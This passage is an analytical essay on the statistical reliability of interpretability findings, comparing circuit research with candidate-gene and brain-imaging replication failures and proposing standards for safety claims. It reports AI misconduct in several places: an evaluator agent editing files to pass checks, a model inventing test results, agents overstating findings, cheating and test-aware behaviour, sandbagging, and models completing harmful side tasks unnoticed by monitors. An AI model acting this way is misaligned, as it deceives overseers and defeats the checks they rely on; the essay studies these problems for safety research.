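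In *Lessons from complex trait genetics*, a Viewpoint article in *Cortex*, Fürtjes (2023) advised imaging researchers to stop linking single brain regions to complex traits, to use larger samples, and to test the whole brain as geneticists test the whole genome. Fürtjes also advised them to share summary results so that they can be pooled, and to borrow statistical methods that geneticists had developed for data in which neighbouring measurements are related.

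Most of this advice had not yet become routine. *Psychiatric neuroimaging at a crossroads* (Dall'Aglio, Urbina Johanson and colleagues, 2024) examined the ten most recent brain imaging studies of young people's mental health in each of three leading journals. Half of the 30 studies analysed brain regions chosen in advance, and only five included an independent replication sample. The median sample size in each journal was between 158 and 256 people, although some studies used nearly 12,000. Thirty papers are too few for precise percentages, but they suggest that small studies are still being published alongside those using large cohorts.

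### Successful examples and missing failures

Interpretability researchers often publish through preprints, blog posts and company reports, which lets them share and criticise results quickly. But Lan and colleagues point out that much of the criticism stays in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where later readers may never find it. Failed replications that are too small for a paper end up there as well.

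Developers also have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models. If a company does not release a model's weights, outsiders cannot repeat its analysis of the model's circuits. Journals and academics tend to favour positive results, but in safety evaluations the more attractive result is often negative, such as finding no sign of deception. Selective publication could then leave out the studies that detected a problem rather than those that found nothing.

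Readers also can't easily judge a few successful examples without knowing how many the researchers tried. Suppose a method gives the right explanation only 5% of the time. A researcher who tries it on 60 inputs will find three good examples on average, enough for a convincing figure. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, avoided this problem. It presented detailed case studies but disclosed that the method had given satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

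Such disclosure is rare among researchers who interpret neural networks trained on genetic data. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers and checked its work by hand on 100 of them. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and only 2.81% used laboratory experiments. Most papers reported one to three successes and did not say whether the researchers had looked at other cases.

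Zhou and colleagues then tested five methods on three networks that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Each method scored how much every position in a DNA sequence mattered to the prediction. The average correlation between the scores of any two methods was at most 0.373. The most similar pair had a Jaccard overlap of 0.494 for the 20 most important positions. This means they shared about 13 of the 20, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half.

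Zhou and colleagues also compared the explanations with known binding sites. All five methods did reasonably well on a protein with a long, distinctive binding site. For two other proteins, the positions the methods highlighted almost never matched the real site, although it was still easy to find individual sequences where a method looked successful. Zhou and colleagues want researchers to report failures as systematically as clinical trials report side effects.

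### An audit that ran the code

Reviewers of interpretability papers usually judge the text and seldom run the code, and they have less and less time to run it. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce its results and tests whether the findings apply to new models or data.

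A study published in February 2026 checked 30 interpretability projects for reproducibility and coherence. AI agents had written 20 of them. Ten of these tried to repeat known findings, including the IOI circuit, and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten projects were published work by human researchers. More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the conclusions followed from the results.

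These rates sound worse than they are because the evaluator ran each check three times and counted even a single failure. With ten reproducibility checks, each project had 30 chances to fail. If each run independently had a 2% chance of wrongly failing a sound project, the project would have a 45% chance of failing at least once. Some checks were also minor, such as whether any block of code repeated another, and the human judges often disagreed with the evaluator on that check.

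None of the 20 AI-written projects adequately reported the uncertainty or statistical significance of its main results, while six of the ten human-written ones did. But the human-written projects passed 79% of all the checks and the AI-written ones about 75%, so the problems were not confined to AI-written research.

Some of the failures were serious. An AI agent trying to repeat the IOI finding concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, which means it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published answer from its training. Another agent reported a circuit for unanswerable questions, although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Among the human-written projects, one lacked the code for two of its reported analyses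 and another contained a file that would not open.

Three of the researchers also judged the projects by hand, one researcher per project, and found 87 problems. The AI evaluator found 67 of these and 51 that the human judges had missed. Its verdicts agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it could not run the code. In early tests, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

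The audit shows that running a project's code can reveal contradictions that are not apparent from a polished report. It took about an hour per human-written project, compared with more than three hours for a human reviewer. However, the 30 projects are not a random sample of interpretability research, and the 20 written by AI are better evidence about AI agents than about the published literature.

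### Replications and published failures

Interpretability researchers have begun to organise replication. Lan and colleagues report that Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of work on interpretability and AI safety. They propose going further with "continuous reviewing", in which researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform, linked to the original claims, and could add to them at any time. The community would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines.

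Their proposal also includes a record of which claims depend on which others. This could help prevent a repeat of the serotonin transporter story. If a later study cast doubt on a circuit, readers could see at once which safety claims relied on it, instead of tracing them through years of citations.

Major laboratories have published failures too. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes using sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests unlike those in their training data. The team said it would therefore give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Because the team had invested heavily in the method, this is strong evidence that laboratories don't publish only successes, but it does not show how many other failures remain unpublished.

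Lan and colleagues acknowledge that continuous reviewing would depend on researchers taking part. Checking someone else's circuit usually earns less credit than finding a new one. Hewitt could refuse to publish a new finding until its authors had replicated it, but a review platform cannot block a preprint or a company post. The pressure to replicate would therefore have to come from the people who rely on the claim, such as regulators and customers.

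## How far the comparison holds

The histories of candidate genes and brain imaging suggest an argument against trusting circuit research:

1. Candidate-gene and fMRI studies produced many false findings because of small samples, many tests, flexible and circular analysis, confounding and selective publication.
2. Interpretability research has the same problems.
3. It lacks the safeguards that later helped the older fields.
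4. So many of its findings are probably false.

Each step is partly right, but the conclusion is too broad.

### How badly the older fields failed

Candidate-gene research on depression failed almost completely, but brain imaging did not. When Carp ran thousands of analysis pipelines on one experiment, the original findings largely held up. The weakest imaging results were correlations between brain activity and personality in samples of a few dozen people or fewer, while maps of the regions that respond to a task were more reliable.

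Patching resembles the more reliable kind of imaging study. Researchers compare the same network on two prompts, much as a finger-tapping study compares the same person tapping and resting, and the effects are often large. Treating an active "deception feature" as a sign of deception is closer to reverse inference, which has a worse record. A general comparison with brain imaging is therefore little help in judging any particular finding.

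### Which causes carry over

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial neural networks, lists reasons why such networks are easier to study than brains. For example, researchers can record how every neuron responds to as many inputs as they like. They can also copy a network exactly, change only one component, and build whatever null model they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mostly criticizes the field but agrees that this access gives it an advantage over other sciences.

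These advantages help with some causes of error much more than others:

| Cause of error | In circuit research | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples | Much easier to avoid | Prompts are almost free, though templates and trained networks are often few |
| Many tests | Just as serious | A network has thousands of components to search |
| Flexible analysis | Probably worse | Trying another setting can take minutes |
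| Circular analysis | Easier to avoid | New prompts cost little, but a flawed score stays flawed |
| Confounding | Just as serious | Two sets of prompts usually differ in more than one way |
| Selective publication | Size unknown | Nobody counts the attempts that go unpublished |

Exact measurement does not remove confounding. A researcher can read a deception probe's output to many decimal places, but the probe may be responding to the word "deceptive" in the instructions rather than to deception. Several explanations may also fit a network's behaviour equally well, and better data cannot show which is correct.

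### Replication in an afternoon

Interpretability has no counterpart to the genome-wide threshold or to Hewitt's rule that a new finding needs a replication. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still lists methods for handling multiple tests of circuits among the things statisticians could develop.

Replication is far quicker for neural networks. Sixteen years passed between Caspi's paper on stress and depression and the large test of 18 candidate genes. In the audit by Bai and colleagues, human judges took an average of 2.2 hours to check a project, including rerunning it. One AI-written project had reported a correlation score of 0.66 for its circuit, and the AI evaluator got 0.72. Although the new score was better, the mismatch exposed that the project had used only the first 20 examples, which its report did not disclose.

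*Mechanist* (2026) set AI systems a harder task. It gave them only the main claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers and had them design their own experiments. A successful replication of this kind is more convincing than a rerun of the original code, because a new experiment may not share the original's flaws.

When experiments take little effort, researchers can also test many false hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses about components, of which 10 are true, with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05. About 8 true hypotheses and 50 false ones pass, so only 14% of the positive findings are true. If the laboratory retests those 58 on independent data, the share rises to 72%, and after a third round it reaches 98%. The two extra rounds add only about 67 tests to the original 1,000.

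Now suppose that 20 of the false hypotheses pass every time because of a confounder in the prompts or a flaw in the score. After three rounds, about 5 true hypotheses and those 20 false ones remain, so only about 20% of the surviving findings are true. Quick replication filters out chance results very well, but it doesn't remove errors that every test repeats.

### What "false" would mean

Nobody knows what share of circuit findings would replicate. Duncan and Keller could count replication attempts from 10 years of psychiatric genetics, but interpretability has no comparable record.

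The answer would also depend on the claim. The IOI circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests but easily beat random circuits, so its heads almost certainly matter for the task even though they don't fully account for it. The candidate genes for depression, as a group, did no better than other genes. Circuit researchers probably overstate what a component does, or how complete a circuit is, more often than they pick a component that does nothing.

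### Findings that change what a model does

Some findings are more trustworthy because researchers can use them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's 2025 tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Interpretability researchers made a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to roughly 8%.

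The result is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence that the vector represents only awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind's team describes ruling out side effects of the intervention as a core difficulty of such work.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives further examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that outperformed competing ones. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, led to better designs for another type of language model.

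A technique can work even when the explanation for it is wrong. Antidepressants help some people, although the theory about the serotonin transporter gene was wrong. Similarly, a steering vector can change a model's behavior as intended even if researchers have mislabeled the concept it represents.

### Better methods and real algorithms

Some researchers expect better methods to solve most of these problems. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks and compares it to using a proper debugger instead of guessing from a program's printed output. The essay points to rapid progress. The IOI circuit has 1,664 channels (26 heads with 64 each), while a newer method explains behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the newer circuits come from models trained specially to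 be easier to interpret.

The essay also acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of success, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This makes statistics more important, because researchers need a way to tell whether a new method is really better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be, are statistical remedies.

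People who hope to understand a network fully usually believe that it contains a real algorithm. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that researchers can read algorithms off the weights, and that they understand some parts of a network well enough to write the weights for those parts by hand.

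Writing the weights by hand is a demanding test, because a wrong algorithm would usually produce a part that doesn't work. But success shows only that the algorithm can do the job, and the trained network may do it another way. Someone who believes in a single true algorithm therefore has even more reason to look for evidence that rules out the alternatives.

Some evidence supports the belief at the level of algorithms. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. Claims about what a network computes may therefore be more reliable than claims about which heads compute it.

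### Exploration before confirmation

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that a young field should not copy the habits of a mature one. Researchers use significance tests to compare hypotheses they already have, but interpretability researchers often don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. Olah and Jermyn instead look for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact. When Robert Hooke saw cells under a microscope in the seventeenth century, he didn't need a p-value, and his discovery would have been just as real if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting samples.

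They also warn against measuring the wrong thing rigorously. In their own work on dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, summary statistics once made a new technique look promising. They didn't realize the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features.

This is a good defence of exploration, but the signal of structure needs a comparison too. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that a striking saliency map may only reflect the structure of the original picture, which researchers can check by comparing it with a map from a random network. The signal of structure also can't support a claim that a model has no circuit for deception, because there would be no pattern to see.

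*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) adds a historical argument. In 1609 Galileo's telescope was valuable for spotting distant ships, and there was no practical reason to point it at the sky, but he did so anyway and discovered the moons of Jupiter. After a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing serious questions about astronomy, Bau agreed and revised the essay.

Curiosity is a good reason to study a circuit, but it doesn't justify believing a claim about it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore exempts exploratory work from its proposed standards. Problems arise when other people treat exploratory results as established, as they did with findings on the serotonin transporter.

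### Judging a tool by its usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on complete reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on a "proxy task", a test that researchers can run on today's models. The team adopted this approach partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It often judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but later decided that this had revealed little about what they were good for. It learned more by comparing them with ordinary probes, and the results led it to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

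Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly want researchers to judge a finding by the decisions it makes possible. They argue that practical use helps show that a finding reflects the model and not the method of analysis. They also want comparisons with simpler techniques, since on one benchmark prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods.

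Critics worry that such tests would discourage research whose uses are hard to predict. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but recommends that they set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task on which the insight helps.

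A bigger worry for safety claims is that usefulness is hard to judge when failures are invisible. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Orgad and colleagues describe the problem of verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanism as largely unsolved. Practical tests are most convincing when a failure would be quick and obvious, such as when a method is meant to make a model refuse a request.

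### Genetics or brain imaging as a guide

Geneticists recovered from their replication failures mainly by searching the whole genome in very large samples instead of testing a few genes chosen in advance. Brain imaging researchers had no single remedy, and they still disagree about how to analyse a scan.

Geneticists had the advantage of an agreed list of variants to test. A variant is at the same place in everyone's genome, so a second laboratory can test the same one. Circuit researchers have to choose among heads, neurons, connections and features, and each newly trained sparse autoencoder produces a new list of features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can change from one autoencoder to the next even when the features as a group cover the same part of the activations.

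Neuroscientists faced a similar choice. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists first tried to explain vision through single cells that respond to faces or other objects, then turned to patterns across many cells, and later to how those patterns change over time. Brain imaging is a closer guide than genetics to how circuit research goes wrong, because imaging and circuit results both depend heavily on how researchers divide up the system and analyse it.

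Genetics is still a useful guide to searching a neural network. Once researchers have chosen a unit, such as the attention head, they can test every one and publish all the results, including the weak ones, instead of starting with those that fit an appealing explanation.

### What a genome-wide approach would cost

Testing the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on 1,000 prompts takes only 144,000 patched runs per task. But this can miss heads that back each other up, such as those that take over from the Name Mover Heads. Testing every pair would take about 10 million runs, and every group of three about 490 million. There are more than 700 trillion possible groups of ten. Geneticists can usually test one variant at a time because the effects of different variants mostly add up, but the effects of a network's components may not.

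Testing a claim about networks in general would also require many trained networks, as a GWAS requires many people. Researchers could train hundreds of copies of a very small model, but not of the largest models.

The greater loss would be in understanding. The 635 places in the genome that geneticists have linked to depression do not explain how it develops, but they help researchers predict risk and decide where to look for causes. A list of 5,000 connections that each slightly affect refusals would be less useful to a developer who needs to know how a model will respond to an unfamiliar request, because that requires an account of how the connections work together.

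Circuit researchers can search broadly and still study mechanisms by screening all the components first and then running experiments on the strongest ones. They can often begin these experiments the same day, whereas a geneticist may need years to find out how a variant affects the body.

Interpretability researchers would still lack an estimate of how much there is to explain, which geneticists had from the start. Twin studies had estimated the total genetic contribution to depression, so geneticists could see how much their variants left unexplained. *High-Dimensional Statistics* reports no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation of a network is complete, and suggests measuring the share of a model's behaviour that a circuit explains. Faithfulness is the nearest existing measure, but it varies too much with the type of ablation to serve this purpose.

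## Standards for a safety claim about a circuit

Developers already use evidence from inside their models to help judge whether a model is safe to release. So far this evidence has mostly supported conclusions about behaviour, and it has come more often from features and other readouts of activations than from circuits.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, was Anthropic's first to use mechanistic interpretability tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs. Attribution graphs trace how features combine to produce an output, and are the closest of these tools to circuits. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic used evidence from the model's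 internals to interpret this behaviour. The evidence indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description can be plausible and wrong. They therefore used other methods to check their examples from an audit of Opus 4.6.

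Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes using the same tool on Claude Mythos 5.1. An AI investigator reread transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations contained. In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no tools for running code. The transcript alone shows that the test result was invented. The autoencoder described the activations as a fabricated summary, which suggests that the model was not simply confused.

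Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated a significant problem with the model's goals. This is a modest and reasonable use of internal evidence. But all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, and further training can change a network. A safety claim used to decide whether to release the model would need the same analysis of the final version.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

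Regulators may also come to rely on such evidence. Mahale quotes the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Annex IV, technical documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions about them.

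The EU's 2026 amendment of the Act kept these provisions but moved the deadlines. Providers of standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The amendment also simplifies some duties for smaller organisations (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time.

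The quoted wording does not require a circuit. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic through its design, training data and inputs. But a provider who files a circuit should expect someone to check it, and Mahale's results suggest that even very simple statements would be unreliable. The simplest statement for an affected person had only two possible versions, yet two settings picked at random led to different versions 39.5% of the time. A rejected applicant's explanation could therefore depend on which software options the analyst chose.

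### Matching the standard to the decision

A researcher who wants to know which head to study next can afford to be wrong half the time. A developer who releases a model because of a circuit cannot. The standard should therefore depend on how people will use the claim:

- An exploratory finding suggests what to study next.
- Supporting evidence strengthens a safety argument that would hold without it.
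- Deciding evidence is evidence without which the developer would not release the model.

Anthropic already makes a version of this distinction in one of its risk reports, which lists the interpretability work under "exploratory" investigations. Each standard proposed below addresses an error that misled geneticists, brain imagers or circuit researchers.

| Standard | Error it prevents | Main cost | What counts as failing | Needed from |
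|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched null | Crediting a component with what any component would show | Repeating the analysis, often 100 times or more | The result lies within the range of the null results | Exploratory |
| Claim and refuting result stated in advance | Fitting the claim to the results | Having to report failures | The refuting result occurs, or the claim changes afterwards | Supporting |
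| Held-out templates | Mistaking a quirk of the wording for a general mechanism | Writing varied prompts | The effect disappears or reverses on new templates | Supporting |
| Known-answer test | Trusting a method that misses mechanisms or invents them | Training networks with planted mechanisms | The error rates are too high for the decision | Supporting |
| Report of all explanations that fit | Presenting one of several explanations as the only one | Searching for rivals | A rival fits equally well and would lead to a different decision | Supporting |
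| Multiverse | Depending on one choice of settings | Computing time | Too few settings support the claim, or random circuits do as well | Deciding |
| Replication by an outside team | Errors and incentives that one team shares | Giving outsiders access | The outside team gets a different result with its own prompts | Deciding |

For an exploratory finding, a matched null and a count of the components the researcher examined are enough. Requiring all seven standards would slow exploration so much that researchers would miss things, and a wrong lead does little damage if nobody relies on it.

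Stating what result would refute a claim is the easiest standard to satisfy on paper. The claim "these heads are involved in refusals" is almost impossible to refute, because almost every head has some small effect. A better claim is that ablating eight named heads will lower the refusal rate by at least 20 percentage points on another team's prompts, and that ablating eight random heads will lower it by less than five. Readers can then tell in advance which results would count against the claim.

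A claim that passes every test except the multiverse analysis can still serve as supporting evidence, with a note listing the settings that contradict it. But if a random set of heads does just as well as the circuit, the claim can't serve even as supporting evidence.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

A known-answer test applies a method to a network whose mechanism the testers know because they put it there. This test can reveal misses as well as false positives, while a null model can reveal only false positives because it contains no mechanism to miss.

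The simplest planted networks are compiled by Tracr, but their weights look nothing like those of a trained network. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, provides more realistic networks that are trained but still have known circuits. For each network, the team chose an algorithm and assigned its steps to particular components. They then trained the network until swapping a component's activation changed the output as it would in the algorithm. The training also taught the network to produce its output without influence from components that had no assigned step.

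Geng and colleagues used ten of these networks to test faithfulness itself. When they ran the planted circuits with everything else replaced, the circuits gave the full network's answers at least 97% of the time. They then compared each planted circuit with altered versions of the same size. Faithfulness favoured the worse-behaving circuit in at most 9.3% of these pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, but in up to 77% when the values were zeros (zero ablation). In one network, the circuits wrongly favoured under zero ablation were worse by an average of 61 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the behavioural test did not use zeros, but errors this large are a good reason to exclude zero ablation from a multiverse before seeing which conclusion it supports.

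To test a search method, researchers compare the connections it returns with the planted ones. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, of which 50 form the planted circuit, and a method returns 60 connections, 40 of them correct. It has missed 10 of the 50 planted connections, or 20%. It has also wrongly included 20 of the other 950, a false positive rate of about 2%. Those 20 make up a third of the circuit it reports, so quoting only the 2% would make the method look much better than it is.

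### Auditing games

Larger models need a different kind of known-answer test. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with four auditing teams. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

AI agents can now act as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who rarely see that data.

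If every model in an auditing game has a hidden objective, the game can measure only misses. An auditor who always reported a hidden objective would never miss one, so the game also needs models without one, and the auditors must not know how many of these there are. Suppose a team investigates 20 models with a planted objective and 20 without. It finds the objective in 18 of the first group and wrongly reports one in 3 of the second. Its estimated miss rate is 10% and its estimated false positive rate is 15%. With so few models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 3% to 30% for misses and from about 5% to 36% for false positives.

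The clean models should go through the same kind of extra training as the others, but on harmless material. Otherwise the auditors might detect only that a model has recently had unusual training.

### Why success may not carry over

Planted mechanisms are probably easier to find than natural ones. InterpBench's training confines the algorithm to chosen components and stops the others from interfering. Ordinary training does neither, so a natural mechanism may be spread over many components, share those components with other tasks, or have backups.

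Hidden objectives have a similar weakness. Developers usually create them with brief training on a narrow theme, which may leave obvious traces. A goal that emerged gradually throughout training could be subtler. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, reports that Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave across many situations. The misbehaviour was not subtle, and Anthropic inferred from this that natural misalignment on that scale would be easy to notice. The inference is weak because a natural case need not resemble the ones researchers know how to produce.

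Researchers can reduce the problem by testing the method on planted mechanisms that are increasingly hard to find. They might train the model on fewer examples of the objective, spread the examples through its ordinary training, or penalise the model whenever a probe detects the objective. If a method finds 95% of the strong cases, 70% of the medium ones and 20% of the faint ones, a developer knows roughly where it stops working. Nobody knows how faint a naturally occurring mechanism would be, however, so the developer still cannot calculate a miss rate for the real model.

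Failure to find an obvious planted mechanism is more informative than success. Such a mechanism is easier to find than a natural one, so a method that misses it is unlikely to find natural ones, but a method that finds it may still miss them.

### One claim from start to finish

In the claim that "these components signal that the model thinks it is being tested", the word "thinks" needs a measurable meaning. Here it means that the components respond differently when the model treats a situation as a test, and that this difference affects the model's behavior.

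*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used only one task. This behavioural evidence also doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 believed the line, since the model may have read it as a hint to behave well.

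Suppose a team suspects that 12 attention heads carry the signal in a model that behaves like Fable 5.2. The results below are invented.

1. The team states its prediction. Adding the line lowered cheating by 27 points. If the team keeps the line but patches the 12 heads with their values from the prompt without it, at least half of the cheating should return, which would bring the rate from 7% to 20.5% or more. A smaller rise refutes the claim. The actual rate is 25%.
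2. For a null, the team patches 100 random groups of 12 heads from the same layers. None raises the rate as much, so p = 1/101, or about 0.01.
3. The team chose the heads on 15 templates and now measures the effect on 15 others, which a colleague wrote. Some are genuine requests that mention tests, such as a teacher asking for help with an exam. Others are tests that don't look like tests.
4. The heads might respond to artificial-looking text rather than to tests. The team tries genuine but odd requests, and the heads mostly stay quiet. They do respond to some role-playing games, so the report has to say that "this is fiction" remains a possible explanation on those prompts.
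5. The team listed 48 combinations of settings in advance. The prediction holds in 41 of them, or 85%, and random groups of heads satisfy it in 2.
6. For a known-answer test, the team trains copies of the model to change their behaviour whenever they recognise a test. A probe on the 12 heads raises an alarm in 90 of 100 conversations in which a copy did so, and in 20 of 400 ordinary conversations. Its sensitivity is therefore 90% and its false alarm rate 5%.
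7. An outside team repeats the main experiment with prompts of its own and gets a rate of 22%.

The claim has passed, apart from the trouble with role-playing, but an alarm does not necessarily mean the model thinks it is being tested. The probability that it does also depends on how often the model thinks so, which varies widely between settings. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's natural language autoencoders showed test awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real sessions.

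At 1% prevalence, the model thinks it is being tested in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and the probe raises an alarm in 90 of them. It also raises false alarms in 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are true.

| Setting | Share of conversations the model treats as tests | True alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
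| Real use | 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Coding benchmark | 26% | 2,340 | 370 | 86% |

The same probe on the same heads is trustworthy on the benchmark, but most of its alarms in real use are false. The estimate that 15% of alarms are true is uncertain, because 20 false alarms in 400 conversations are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from about 3.3% to 7.6%, which would put the share of true alarms between 22% and 11%. To raise that share to 90%, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, and it would need thousands of ordinary conversations to confirm that it had.

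The probe can still be useful, because someone who reviews the alarms will find a true case in about one of every six or seven conversations instead of one in a hundred. But a developer who treated each alarm as a true case would usually be wrong.

Error rates matter for overall percentages too. Anthropic gave 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 a score of at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A score of 6 means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. To correct such a figure for errors, researchers can use

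true share = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If Anthropic's method had the same error rates as the invented probe, the true share would be (0.43 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 45%. If the false alarm rate were 20% instead of 5%, the true share would be 33%.

The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic says little about how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. The criticism is fair because a model that notices tests and behaves the same is much less worrying than one that behaves better only when it notices. The first step of the worked example measures this effect, as did Anthropic's earlier test-awareness experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

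### Claims that something is absent

Suppose a developer tests a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 1%, a million similar requests would still produce 10,000 failures. A useful approximation for the highest plausible rate after n trials without a failure is

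3 / n

Showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials.

The approximation assumes that the trials are independent and that the developer would notice every failure. If the 300 prompts come from 10 templates and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the template, there are only 10 independent trials, and a failure rate of 26% across templates is still plausible. If the developer notices only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 2%.

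Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 contains a claim of this type about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to appear less capable. An AI grader read 500 randomly chosen transcripts from chemical and biological weapons tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Even if the grader were perfect and the transcripts independent, sandbagging rates of up to 0.6% in the weapons tests and 1% in the cybersecurity tests would remain plausible. But skilful sandbagging looks like an honest mistake, so the grader could miss much of it. Anthropic fairly describes the audit as "lightweight".

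Developers can measure how much a monitor misses by telling a model to misbehave. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. It succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when the monitor could not. These figures include attempts in which the model failed at the side task, so the monitor missed a larger share of the completed ones. If the model completed the task in half of its attempts, a 16% success rate would mean that the monitor missed about a third of the completed tasks.

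Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its safety argument as a series of numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that several later claims treat a lack of evidence of misalignment as evidence that there is none. That reasoning is sound only if oversight would probably have caught the problem, so most of the effort should go into testing the first claim. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes. If a model recognises the trials as tests, even 30,000 of them provide little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* raises the same concern about artificial scenarios.

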